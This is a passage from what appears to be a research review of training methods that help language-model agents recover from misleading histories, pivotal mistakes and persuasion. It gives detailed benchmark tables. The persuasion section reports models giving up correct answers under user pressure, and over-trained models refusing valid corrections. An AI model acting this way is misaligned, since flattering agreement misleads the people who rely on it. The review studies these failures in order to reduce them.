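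Clearing history also helped on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, although Wan and colleagues did not test the preference training there. An agent that cut its history from 12 rounds to six answered 29.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 23.4 to 25.0 percent for agents that always kept a fixed number of recent rounds.

Summaries can themselves become misleading history. When a summary replaced the whole history, the agent answered before its step limit in 63.7 percent of runs, up from 29.3 percent with clearing alone, but the accuracy of these early answers fell from 56.0 to 37.4 percent. Some summaries presented guesses as facts. For example, one described a television series as matching every clue but then noted that nothing confirmed one of the actors. Summarizing still scored slightly higher overall in this test than clearing everything.

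### What the attention measurement shows

Wan and colleagues looked for signs of this copying in the model's attention. They measured how much each token in a new reply attends to tokens within five positions of the same place in earlier replies. They call this diagonal attention because it appears as diagonal lines on a chart of the attention weights. They measured it in the model's last layer and averaged it over that layer's attention heads, which each compute attention separately.

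The model's attention to its earlier replies grew as the history got longer, while its attention to the environment's messages stayed fairly steady. Training reduced diagonal attention by about 11 percent with short histories and 14.5 percent with the full history. Overall attention to earlier replies fell less, so the model didn't simply stop attending to them.

This pattern is consistent with copying, but as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that diagonal attention causes the bad actions. An agent's replies usually follow a fixed format of a thought and then an action, and a model may look at matching positions just to reproduce that format. The training could also have improved the actions in some other way and changed the attention as a side effect. A better test would be to block attention to those positions while the agent runs, without any training. The editing experiments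 on chat transcripts are another reason for caution, since Li and colleagues found that harmful replies received no more attention than harmless ones.

### The mistake that decides a run

Clearing the history can stop an agent from copying a bad step, but it can't undo the step's effects. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem in ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks, such as heating an egg, by typing commands. ALFWorld has a solver that calculates the shortest way to finish the task from any point. *PIVOTOPD* calls an action a *pivotal mistake* if it makes the remaining path longer or the task impossible.

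Three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 235 billion parameters, attempted 140 tasks. Of the 262 failed runs, 155 contained a pivotal mistake. The first such mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then continued for another 18 to 21 turns without recovering.

He and colleagues replayed Qwen3-8B's 72 failures of this kind with different interventions:

| Intervention | Success in the replay (percent) |
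|---|---|
| None | 8.2 |
| The model chooses again at the pivotal turn | 6.9 |
| The solver chooses one later action | 17.2 |
| The solver corrects the pivotal mistake | 59.0 |
| The mistake stays, and the solver chooses the next two actions | 58.3 |

Two good actions after the mistake therefore helped about as much as preventing it. Retrying the pivotal turn did not help, because Qwen3-8B gave its mistaken action a median probability of 0.999 and so almost always repeated it. In sharded mathematics conversations, by contrast, retrying often works.

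Ordinary self-distillation left most of this problem unsolved. It cut failures on the 140 tasks from 79 to 56 percent, but failures after a pivotal mistake only from 51 to 49 percent. As with DPO, training made wrong answers less likely without making the right one likely. The probability of the mistaken actions fell almost to zero, but that of the correct action stayed below 1 percent at every pivotal turn.

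### Training on the turns after the mistake

PivotOPD adds two kinds of training to reinforcement learning, one for avoiding mistakes and one for recovering from them. Most environments have no solver, so a larger model reads each finished run, picks up to five turns where the agent may have gone wrong, and names a better action for each. A turn counts as pivotal if the agent's action differed from the one the larger model named. In ALFWorld, among failed runs where the solver identified a pivotal mistake, the larger model picked a turn within one step of the first such mistake 78 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for random selection.

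The larger model supplies only the name of the action. A frozen copy of the agent receives it as a hint and works out the full reply in its own style, so the agent never has to imitate another model's wording. The hinted copy has two jobs:

- *Prevention:* it scores the reply that the agent actually gave at the pivotal turn, and reverse KL moves the agent away from the mistake.
- *Recovery:* at the next one or two turns, with the mistake still in place, the hinted copy writes a new reply. The agent trains on this reply without seeing the hint, using forward KL.

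Suppose an agent takes a tomato when the task needs an egg. Training for prevention makes the agent less likely to take the tomato at that turn. Training for recovery starts with the agent already holding the tomato and teaches it to put the tomato down, then take the egg.

The recovery part uses the hinted copy's replies because the agent would almost never produce the right one itself. Let *p* be the agent's probability of the recovery action and *q* its probability with the hint. If training uses actions sampled from the agent, the expected change in that action's score is proportional to

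*p* × (*w* − *w̄*),

where *w* is the training signal for the recovery action and *w̄* is the average signal over the agent's actions. With *p* = 0.001 and signals between −5 and 5, this can't exceed 0.01. If training instead samples from the hinted copy and caps the signal at δ, the change is at least

δ × (*q* − *p*),

provided that the hint multiplies the action's probability by at least *e*^δ. With δ = 5 and *q* = 0.8, this is about 4, or 400 times as large.

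Lin and colleagues found no such advantage for forward KL when they applied both versions to the student's own answers. In ALFWorld, replacing forward KL with reverse KL on the recovery turns lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 73.7 to 64.5 percent.

He and colleagues compared PivotOPD with 13 other training methods. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs:

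| Success (percent) | ALFWorld | WebShop | Questions answered by searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.3 | 7.0 | 18.4 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 75.0 | 37.5 |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 46.7 | 18.2 | 43.3 |
| Best other method for each task | 90.8 | 79.7 | 45.6 |
| PivotOPD | 93.0 | 81.9 | 47.4 |

PivotOPD beat the best alternative by only about two points on each task, but by 5.5 to 8.6 points with Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-8B scored about ten points lower in ALFWorld when it had to find its own mistakes, so the method also depends partly on the larger model.

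He and colleagues measured recovery directly by restarting agents just after the same 72 pivotal mistakes. The untrained model completed the task in 8.3 percent of replays, compared with 20.3 percent after ordinary self-distillation, 45.8 percent after prevention training alone and 72.7 percent after both kinds of training. The model given both did better than the untrained model on 60 of the mistakes and worse on none.

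This is strong evidence that an agent can learn to repair a bad state, but the untrained Qwen3-8B made all of those mistakes. A trained agent might be worse at repairing the rarer mistakes it still makes, as Kumar and colleagues found with self-correction in mathematics. A higher recovery rate also may not raise overall success much. With prevention alone, Qwen3-1.7B scored 72.5 percent in ALFWorld, only 1.2 points below the full method, although He and colleagues gave prevention a much larger weight in that version.

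The agents in these experiments saw at most the last five turns, so a pivotal mistake soon dropped out of the input even though its effects on the environment remained. PivotOPD shows that training can help an agent continue from a bad situation, but provides less evidence on whether the agent could resist a long transcript full of its own errors.

Longer tasks are also harder to train on. Beyond the first recovery turn, the method needs a copy of the environment that can replay the run exactly, which a live website can't provide. When the agent practised two recovery turns in ALFWorld, each training step took almost twice as long as with GRPO, not counting the search for mistakes. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, PivotOPD raised an NVIDIA model's success rate by 3.2 points, but He and colleagues switched off the recovery part for this test, so the result is evidence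 only for prevention.

### Manufactured errors and natural ones

Waiting for an agent to make useful mistakes is slow, and it can be hard to tell which step went wrong. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) instead added errors to correct runs from two collections of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one randomly chosen earlier step in each run to contain one of four errors: faulty reasoning, a wrong tool or argument, a misread result, or reliance on outdated information. Everything after that step stayed the same, including the last step, so any difference in how a scoring program rates the last step must come from the error in the history.

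Kim and colleagues used these runs to train a reward signal rather than to fine-tune the agent. They wanted to score each step with little computation, using the agent's internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes). Small classifiers trained on these activations worked well after clean histories but much worse after corrupted ones. They often scored a wrong step that fitted the corrupted history above a correct step that repaired it. Used as a reward, they would have trained the agent to continue its mistakes. Classifiers based on attention did better than chance on the same test.

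However, Kim and colleagues describe that test inconsistently. In the main text, both the wrong steps and the repairs follow a corrupted history. In the appendix, only the repairs do, and the wrong steps follow a clean one. If the appendix is right, the attention classifier could have scored well just by detecting whether the history was corrupted.

PAIR combines the two signals by using one classifier to score a step from the activations and another to adjust the score using attention. The second classifier trains on both clean and corrupted runs. It worked almost as well on types of error left out of its training, though two of the four types had only 10 and 22 wrong steps to test on.

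Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.9 percent on GTA and 45.0 percent on ToolBench when trained using GRPO with PAIR as the reward, compared with 18.5 and 38.8 percent when it was rewarded only for the final answer. Using GPT-4o-mini to judge each step led to scores nearly as high, at 23.9 and 42.0 percent. The GTA results are uncertain because the test scored only 53 tasks and repeated runs varied by several points. Kim and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

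Keeping the rest of the run unchanged makes the comparison clean but leaves an inconsistent history. A rewritten step might call the wrong tool, while the transcript still shows the right tool's output and later steps that proceed correctly. Natural errors usually have consequences, and an agent trained only on artificial errors would get little practice dealing with those consequences.

Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, make a similar objection to planted errors and train on an agent's natural failures instead. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt tasks in a computer terminal and saved the transcript and the machine's state after each failed attempt. A much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from the failed state, told only that the attempt had failed. The researchers kept continuations that passed the task's hidden tests and used them for SFT. The failed history stayed in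 the input, but the loss covered only the continuation, so the agent did not learn to produce the mistakes.

The next stage was reinforcement learning on new failures that the agent produced during training. For each stored failure it practised on, the agent made 16 separate attempts to recover from the same machine state, and attempts that passed the tests earned a reward under GRPO. The most recent failures were used first, and the oldest were discarded when the store was full, so the agent practised on mistakes close to those it was currently making.

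The agent's success rate rose from 20.2 to 34.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of long terminal tasks, and from 45.2 to 58.4 percent on SWE-Bench Verified. Recovery practice doesn't explain all of this gain, because the SFT examples came from a stronger model and four fifths of the groups in reinforcement learning were ordinary tasks that started from a clean machine. TMax-9B, an agent of the same size from the project that supplied the tasks, scored 27.2 and 53.5 percent on the same tests without this recovery training. The difference of 5 to 8 points roughly indicates how much practice on natural failures added, although the two projects' training also differed in other ways. In all five categories of error that Xie and colleagues examined, their agent recovered more often than one trained with standard GRPO.

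## What carries over to code, summarisation and other tasks

Most of the chat experiments train models on school mathematics, because a program can easily check the answers. People ask chat models for many other things, and the studies support three different claims about how far the training reaches:

- *Zero-shot transfer:* a model trains only on mathematics and also improves on a task that was absent from its training.
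- *Transfer after adaptation:* a model trains on mathematics and then on a small number of examples of the new task.
- *Training on each task:* a model trains on thousands of examples of the same kind of task that the researchers test it on.

Only zero-shot transfer can show that a model has learned a general way of handling misleading histories. If the model is first adapted to the new task, some of the improvement may come from the new examples. Training on each task shows that a method isn't limited to mathematics, but not that what a model learns on one task carries over to another.

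### Code after training on mathematics

Chen and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained models the sharded Python tasks from the benchmark by Laban and colleagues. These are the scores:

| Accuracy on sharded code (percent) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.0 | 31.2 | 37.0 | 14.0 |
| SFT | 20.3 | 31.0 | 44.4 | 17.7 |
| DPO | 20.3 | 31.2 | 41.6 | 19.8 |
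| GRPO | 19.0 | 33.6 | 47.2 | 19.0 |
| RLSTA | 25.6 | 35.0 | 55.2 | 20.5 |

RLSTA, which rewards answers that fit the single-prompt solution, raised the scores of all four models. Qwen3-4B gained 18.2 points, and the others gained between 3.6 and 6.5. SFT and DPO helped Qwen3-4B and Llama but neither of the Qwen2.5 models.

The smaller gains could be luck. On 100 code tasks from the same benchmark, Lin and colleagues measured a gain of 16.2 points with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.0 to 25.0, so a single gain of four points is weak evidence. But RLSTA came first for every model, which would happen by chance one time in 256 if the four training methods were equally good and the models were independent. The models share test problems, so the true probability is higher.

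DPO did about as well as SFT here, with an average gain of 2.2 points against 2.3. Llama gained 5.8 points on code from the same DPO run that lowered its score on mathematics problems with corrections by 21.7 points. The code tasks contain no corrections, which may be why the damage doesn't appear in the code score. Chen and colleagues tested the correction setting only on mathematics, so it is unknown whether their training helps when a user changes their mind about what a program should do.

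In a test where a simulated user chose which fact to reveal next, RLSTA raised Llama-3.1-8B's code score from 22.3 to 30.9 percent in conversation, but only from 32.0 to 34.3 percent on single prompts. Better programming in general therefore doesn't seem to explain these gains. CollabLLM, which trains models to ask the user for more information, scored 21.4 percent in the same conversations.

The highest scores came from the version of Qwen3-4B that can reason at length before it answers. RLSTA raised its sharded code score from 62.8 to 79.0 percent with reasoning switched on, but only from 28.5 to 33.3 percent with reasoning switched off.

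### Function calls and database queries

Chen and colleagues also compared RLSTA with RLAAR, which rewards abstaining, on three other tasks. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B and show sharded performance as a percentage of single-prompt performance.

| Relative sharded score (percent) | Function calls | Database queries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.5 | 56.4 | 52.5 |
| RLAAR | 53.0 | 87.3 | 70.2 |
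| RLSTA | 68.8 | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| RLSTA with an instruction to abstain | 70.2 | 76.2 | 64.2 |

RLSTA did much better than RLAAR on function calls, and RLAAR did much better on database queries and code. Chen and colleagues call RLAAR's advantage marginal, but it was 18 points on database queries and 11 on code. They attribute it to RLAAR's training data, which included code. If they are right, RLAAR's code score reflects training on the task. Its lead on database queries may have the same source, since those are also a kind of code.

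RLSTA's results are zero-shot on all three tasks, and its 32-point gain on function calls is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison with RLAAR is less certain because RLAAR's scores again come from its own paper. A relative score can also rise because single-prompt performance falls, and Chen and colleagues don't report single-prompt scores for function calls or database queries.

### Summaries of long documents

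In the benchmark's summarisation task, the user supplies documents in batches and, after each batch, asks the model to rewrite its summary to cover everything so far. The conversation runs to tens of thousands of tokens. Chen and colleagues included this task mainly to check that RLSTA had not damaged the models' ability to use long inputs. They measured coverage, or how well a summary captures the documents' main points.

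| Coverage (percent) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded, untrained | 35.9 | 44.6 | 55.5 | 38.4 |
| Sharded, after RLSTA | 43.3 | 44.1 | 63.2 | 43.4 |
| Single prompt, untrained | 52.4 | 59.4 | 75.0 | 54.9 |
| Single prompt, after RLSTA | 52.0 | 59.0 | 75.8 | 55.5 |

Coverage rose by 5.0 to 7.7 points in three models and fell by half a point in Qwen2.5-7B. Single-prompt coverage changed by less than a point in every model, so the three that improved did not just become better at writing summaries. These results are reassuring about long-context ability, and they are promising but limited evidence of transfer. Lin and colleagues' confidence interval for a change in coverage on the same kind of task extended about 5.5 points in each direction. By that standard, the two larger gains are probably real, but Llama's gain of 5.0 points could be chance.

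Chen and colleagues do not report summarisation scores for SFT, DPO or GRPO. Their results therefore can't show whether preference pairs made from mathematics conversations help a model write summaries, or whether RLSTA's anchor reward matters for this task. Lin and colleagues tested SFT on summaries and found no improvement, but they did not train with DPO.

### One mathematics run, five other tasks

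The broadest zero-shot test is of CCOPD, which trains a model to match the final answer that a frozen copy would give to the clean prompt. Lin and colleagues used only mathematics problems to train each model and to choose which saved version to evaluate, so the other tasks influenced neither step.

Qwen3-8B's average sharded score rose from 48.8 to 68.0 on code, function calls and database queries. On table captions and summaries, it rose from 19.4 to 22.9. The scores for each task show large differences within these groups:

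| Qwen3-8B, score out of 100 | Full prompt, untrained | Sharded, untrained | Sharded, SFT | Sharded, GRPO | Sharded, CCOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 70.4 | 33.2 | 39.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| Function calls | 97.0 | 58.0 | 84.7 | 54.2 | 83.7 |
| Database queries | 88.0 | 54.3 | 68.3 | 49.6 | 70.0 |
| Captions for tables | 38.3 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 24.1 | 29.4 |
| Summaries of documents | 15.4 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 14.4 |

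CCOPD closed about two thirds of the gap to the full prompt on function calls and between 39 and 47 percent of it on code, database queries and captions. The confidence intervals for all four gains exclude zero.

Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points on summaries, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.1, but it had little room to improve because its sharded summaries were already almost as good as those from the full prompt. Qwen3-4B lost much more in conversation, scoring 5.6 compared with 14.3 from the full prompt, and CCOPD raised its sharded score to 10.3. Llama-3.1-8B gained 28.9 points on function calls but almost nothing on captions or summaries. The gains are therefore much less certain to carry over to free-form writing than to tasks with one checkable answer.

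SFT added a surprising 15.7 points on code, function calls and database queries as a group, even though it hadn't improved sharded mathematics at all. It matched CCOPD on function calls and came within two points of it on database queries. Its main weaknesses were code, where it gained 6.1 points to CCOPD's 16.2, and captions, where it gained nothing.

GRPO, by contrast, raised the score on sharded mathematics by almost nine points but lowered the average score on code, function calls and database queries by 3.1. This only partly agrees with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose GRPO models improved on code in three cases out of four. They had kept only conversations whose history lowered the model's accuracy, which may have made the reward more useful, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

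Training with CCOPD on HotpotQA's factual questions improved mathematics by 10.8 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on mathematics itself. This helps rule out extra arithmetic practice as the cause of CCOPD's gains. Lin and colleagues report no SFT run on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on CCOPD. The choice of mathematics problems seems to matter little. Training on the harder DAPO-Math-17K collection gave an average of 51.1 over the five other tasks, compared with 49.8 for the original problems.

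### Adding a few examples of the new task

Chen, Wu and Leskovec adapted their mathematics-trained models to new tasks with supervised fine-tuning. Depending on the model, they used 45 to 67 example conversations for function calls and 96 to 201 for database queries, and they trained the models only on the final answer in each. The models learned to wait for missing facts during the mathematics training. The fine-tuning took at most six hours on one A100 data-centre graphics card.

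| Accuracy (percent) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-13B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, full prompt, untrained | 54.5 | 68.2 | 81.3 | 60.0 | 89.9 |
| Database queries, sharded, untrained | 25.3 | 31.4 | 39.7 | 31.5 | 38.5 |
| Database queries, sharded, adapted | 51.1 | 62.0 | 70.9 | 58.3 | 82.2 |
| Function calls, full prompt, untrained | 89.1 | 88.2 | 95.7 | 58.2 | 74.5 |
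| Function calls, sharded, untrained | 37.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 29.9 |
| Function calls, sharded, adapted | 76.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 65.5 | 89.0 |

These are some of the largest improvements in the experiments, and a developer could easily collect 200 examples. The researchers conclude that the mathematics training taught a general principle and that the extra examples supplied only the answer format.

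However, better formatting can account for much of the improvement. On function calls, the adapted OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4 scored higher in conversation than the untrained models did with the full prompt, by 14.5 points for Phi-4. Training that only recovered the models' existing single-prompt ability couldn't have raised scores above that level. Chen, Wu and Leskovec explain that the scoring program requires a strict format, which both models often got wrong until the new examples corrected it. This must have raised the sharded scores too, so part of the gain in conversation is unrelated to misleading histories.

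Testing the mathematics-trained models on the new tasks before any adaptation, and giving the same few examples to the untrained models, would separate the effects of the two stages. If the untrained models improved nearly as much, the mathematics stage would have contributed little. Without these runs, the result supports using the two stages together, but it isn't evidence of zero-shot transfer.

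### Training on every task separately

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate version of MAIGO on about 6,400 examples of each task, so its gains on function calls, database queries and code are not evidence of transfer. The code results come closest, because the training problems came from two collections of programming exercises, Code Contests and APPS, while the test used HumanEval. The researchers report no scores for any version on a task it wasn't trained on, such as the mathematics version on function calls.

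The single version trained on all four tasks scored 50.5 percent on function calls and 54.4 percent on database queries, compared with 46.8 and 50.0 percent for the versions trained on one task each. It did slightly better on mathematics and slightly worse on code. The tasks don't seem to interfere with one another, which matters for a developer who wants one model for all four.

Zheng and colleagues left out captions and summaries because they wanted scores that didn't depend on a judge. This is a good reason to omit summaries, but captions don't need a judge. Lin and colleagues scored them with BLEU, a formula that measures overlap with reference texts. MAIGO's effect on free-form writing is unknown.

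Training directly on function calls improved function-call scores less in one study than zero-shot transfer from mathematics did in another. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on thousands of function-call conversations, its sharded score rose only from 17.8 to 18.2 percent. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on mathematics, its function-call score rose by 26.7 points. RLSTA shows the same contrast between the two groups that tested it. Direct practice should help at least as much as unrelated practice, so differences in the models, test sets and training settings must matter more here than the choice of training task. A low score for a method trained on one task in one study is therefore weak evidence that the method doesn't transfer.

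### Preference pairs from long chats

*Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) uses a different kind of preference training, based on everyday conversation instead of mathematics. Its data come from Multi-Session Chat, a collection of conversations that continue over several sessions. The chosen answer fits the current state of the conversation, and the rejected one comes from its history. For example, if a user loved spicy food ten turns ago but now has a stomach ache, the model should stop recommending curry.

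The method, DZ-TiDPO, gives recent turns more weight in the DPO loss and lowers the model's attention scores for earlier turns according to their distance from the current one. In the default setting, text from eight turns back gets about 61 percent of the attention weight it would otherwise have relative to the current turn. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, is exempt.

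On Multi-Session Chat, a judge model preferred Phi-3.5-mini trained with DZ-TiDPO to the untrained version in up to 59.0 percent of comparisons. Ordinary DPO on the same data won 44.6 percent, so it made the model slightly worse at the kind of conversation it was trained on. On UltraChat, a set of more general instructions, DZ-TiDPO won between 49.2 and 51.6 percent of comparisons across two models, so it made little difference there.

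Liao also tested whether the models could drop an outdated instruction when rewriting code. Across a benchmark that includes these tasks, DZ-TiDPO's average inertia, or tendency to stick with the old state, was 7.6 percent lower than DPO's. It was 62.5 percent lower on tasks that involve replacing part of a program with a stand-in for testing.

This is weak evidence that preference training carries over to code. The comparison is with DPO, which had already made the model somewhat worse on chat, not with the untrained model. The change to attention also stays in place during the test and favours recent instructions in any task, so it could improve results on code even if nothing the model learned from the chat pairs applies there. On Multi-Session Chat, neither the new loss nor the attention change beat the untrained model by itself, but Liao doesn't separate their effects on code.

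### A general skill or a habit of answering in full

Lin and colleagues argue that CCOPD teaches a model to base its answer on the user's facts, whatever the subject. Their results could also have a simpler explanation. The table compares each run's effect on sharded mathematics with its average effect on code, function calls and database queries.

| Training on mathematics | Change in mathematics (points) | Change on the other three tasks (points) |
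|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CCOPD | +16.6 | +19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, CCOPD with a 14B teacher | +4.0 | +17.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, CCOPD with a 4B teacher | +1.9 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 0.0 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, distillation from a teacher with the solution | −9.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | +8.8 | −3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, CCOPD | +1.7 | +22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CCOPD | +7.0 | +15.4 |

Several runs barely changed performance in mathematics but added more than 15 points elsewhere, and one made the model much worse at mathematics but better at every other task in the table. This suggests that the models did not simply learn to resist misleading histories in mathematics and then apply this to other tasks. If they had, the runs that helped most in mathematics should also have helped most on the other tasks.

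These runs may have taught the models to end a conversation with a complete answer. Lin and colleagues score only the reply to the user's last message. Suppose a user asks for a function call to book a flight, and gives the seat class only in the last message. A model that has already written most of the call might reply with only the new detail, or confirm the change, and would get no credit. In mathematics, the model usually has to calculate a new total after the last fact anyway, so the same habit would lower its score much less.

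This would also fit GRPO's poor result, because GRPO rewards any reply with the right number, however short, whereas SFT and distillation train the model to write the kind of full solution it would write for a fresh prompt. But this is a conjecture, since Lin and colleagues don't report how often the untrained model's last reply was incomplete.

The zero-shot gains are less likely to come from better formatting in the narrow sense. The models saw no function calls in training, and the untrained Qwen3-8B already wrote almost perfect ones from a single prompt. Lin and colleagues also rescored the replies after extracting the calls with a simple pattern-matching program, and the gain was still 25.7 points. Zheng and colleagues made a similar check on mathematics, scoring replies without the model that normally decides whether a reply counts as an answer. MAIGO's advantage grew from 12.2 to 16.9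 points.

The models may also have learned to answer later. In these tests each model writes its own earlier replies, so a trained model that guesses less has fewer wrong guesses in its history when it gives its final answer. CCOPD and RLSTA train only the last reply, but the change could easily spread to earlier ones. In the planted-answer test, the trained and untrained models had identical histories and their results still differed greatly. This is good evidence that the trained models resist a false claim, but the test covered only mathematics.

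The code results are the best evidence that more than a habit of giving complete final answers carries over. SFT and CCOPD both encourage such answers, but CCOPD gained 10 points more on code. With Llama-3.1-8B, CCOPD raised the sharded code score from 16.8 to 28.3 percent, while the full-prompt score stayed at about 38.5 percent. A program has to satisfy all the user's requirements, so a single outdated assumption can make it fail, and repeating the whole program doesn't help if the assumption is still in it.

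The evidence on function calls fits both explanations. Zheng and colleagues showed with their replays that the model's earlier replies do harm in this task. But a model with no earlier call to refer to also has to write out a complete one.

Two easy tests could settle much of this. Researchers could end each conversation by asking the untrained model to write out its complete answer, using everything the user has said. If its function-call score rose to about 84 percent, most of the transfer on that task would be a habit that a one-sentence instruction can also produce. They could also give trained and untrained models the same stored conversations about code and databases. Any remaining difference would then have to come from how the models use a bad history, not from how they avoid creating one.

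## Telling a misleading history from a useful one

Most of the tests so far reward a model for overcoming its earlier replies and never require it to use them. In the sharded benchmark, the user's messages contain the whole task, so a model that ignored everything it had written would score well. That model would fail if a user asked it to shorten its last paragraph. Conversely, a model trained to stand by its answers may stop changing them even when the user points out a real mistake. A fair test has to count both how often a model accepts something false from the conversation and how often it rejects something true.

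### Resisting false claims and accepting true ones

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, using a test called DuET-PD. A model first answers a multiple-choice question. A simulated user then spends three messages arguing for a plausible wrong option if the answer was right, or for the correct option if it was wrong. Each message states which option is supposedly correct, and six of the seven versions add an appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authority or emotion. After every message, the researchers ask the original question again, but they don't add this check to the conversation. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many professions, and the safety questions come from SALAD-Bench, where the correct option is the safe one.

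To build training data, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B through these conversations on half of the 2,246 questions. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a better reply to each message, refuting the user when they were wrong and agreeing when they were right. Each message gave two preference pairs. The first marked the better reply as preferred over Llama's own, and the second marked the correct option as preferred once that better reply was in the conversation.

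*Resist DPO* used the 24,486 pairs in which the user was wrong. *Holistic DPO* added 22,722 pairs in which the user was right. Both also included about 1,100 pairs that rewarded a correct first answer. The table's last column shows the share of all questions that the model still answered correctly after three misleading messages.

| Llama-3.1-8B (percent) | Right at the start | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Right after misleading messages |
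|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, untrained | 72.03 | 94.16 | 71.65 | 4.21 |
| Safety, Resist DPO | 90.04 | 0.67 | 1.22 | 89.44 |
| Safety, Holistic DPO | 88.98 | 13.98 | 70.33 | 76.54 |
| Knowledge, untrained | 37.38 | 96.65 | 98.74 | 1.25 |
| Knowledge, Resist DPO | 36.46 | 6.57 | 14.35 | 34.07 |
| Knowledge, Holistic DPO | 37.54 | 73.54 | 89.44 | 9.93 |

Resist DPO produced a model that hardly ever changed its answer to a safety question, whether or not the user was right. Its accuracy on these questions was 90.04 percent before the user said anything and 90.16 percent after three messages arguing for the correct option. Both figures are needed to see the problem, because 90.16 percent looks good by itself.

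Holistic DPO did much better on safety questions. It raised accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4.21 to 76.54 percent, and the model still corrected about the same share of its wrong answers as before, 70.33 percent. Part of the gain came because the training also taught the model to choose more safe options before any persuasion. If its starting accuracy had stayed the same, the added resistance to persuasion would have raised the score to only about 62 percent. The correction rate is less certain, because after training the model's first answer was wrong on only about 52 of the 472 safety questions in the test.

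On knowledge questions, the balanced model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers. This is probably because an unsafe option is recognisable whatever the user says in its favour, while a model that gets only 37 percent of the exam right often knows too little to reject a confident claim. Across seven untrained open models, repeating the wrong option without an argument overturned 76 percent of right answers, as many as any of the appeals did.

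The amount of training mattered about as much as the mix of examples. When Tan and colleagues trained Resist DPO on a fifth of its data, it gave up 72.14 percent of right answers on knowledge questions and corrected 92.25 percent of wrong ones, both slightly better than the full Holistic model. The two models were also close on safety questions. But with two fifths of the data, the share of wrong safety answers that Resist DPO corrected fell from 64.76 to 10.39 percent, while Holistic DPO's share never fell below 70 percent. The examples in which the user is right therefore seem mainly to protect against overtraining. A developer could get much of the same result by stopping resistance training early, but would have to measure both kinds of error to know when to stop.

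A system prompt asking the model to consider the evidence carefully was no substitute for training. With it, the share of correct safety answers the model abandoned fell only to 81.05 percent, and the results on knowledge questions barely changed. Stronger models can also resist correction too much. GPT-4o corrected only 26.33 percent of its wrong safety answers when the user argued for the right ones.

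### What makes a balanced model change its answer

The idea of training on both kinds of example comes from *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). In the paper's method, persuasion-balanced training, two small models discuss a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn the program prompts the speaking model in several ways, for example to argue logically or to be hard to convince, so the conversation branches into a tree.

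A reply scores one point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies that branch from it. Suppose the question is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, which was in 1931. A reply that sticks with 1931 and leads to two more correct replies scores 3. An alternative that accepts the wrong date, 1998, and leads to one correct reply scores 1, so the first becomes the chosen answer and the second the rejected one. Resistance examples were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They then fine-tuned on the chosen answers before starting DPO.

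| Accuracy (percent) | 8B, keeps a right answer | 8B, accepts a correction | 70B, keeps a right answer | 70B, accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained only to accept | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Balanced training | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

In both Llama models, balanced training worked better than resistance training, even for resisting misleading history. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this is partly because some resistance runs produced a model that refused to answer any questions. Mistral-7B, the third model in the study, however, kept 64.7 percent of its right answers after resistance training but only 53.0 percent after balanced training. Balanced training also lowered the share of corrections it accepted from 65.6 to 59.2 percent.

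To find what made the balanced 8-billion-parameter model switch answers, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict each switch from several measurements, including how confident each speaker sounded and whether the proposed answer was correct. Only the probabilities that the model gave to its current answer and to the proposed one had a significant effect. Using just those two, the classifier was right 95.91 percent of the time. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it gave the higher probability, which works for trivia because that answer is usually true. This would explain why a similar method did so little for Llama on a difficult exam.

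A model can't use plausibility to check facts that only the user can know. In the physical therapy problem, six weeks of sessions is as plausible as eight, and the user who corrects the number is right. Neither study includes such a conversation, and a model trained to refute users who contradict it might resist the correction. DPO has already lowered accuracy in the correction setting even without such training, so anyone who adds persuasion data should also test ordinary corrections.

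### Whether trained models still use good history

The studies that train on misleading histories include two direct checks for the opposite error. In one, Chen and colleagues rated how closely final answers followed the preceding reply, before and after RLSTA training. Before training, the ratings were about equally high for right and wrong answers. Afterwards, they stayed high for conversations that the untrained model had ended with a right answer and fell noticeably for the others.

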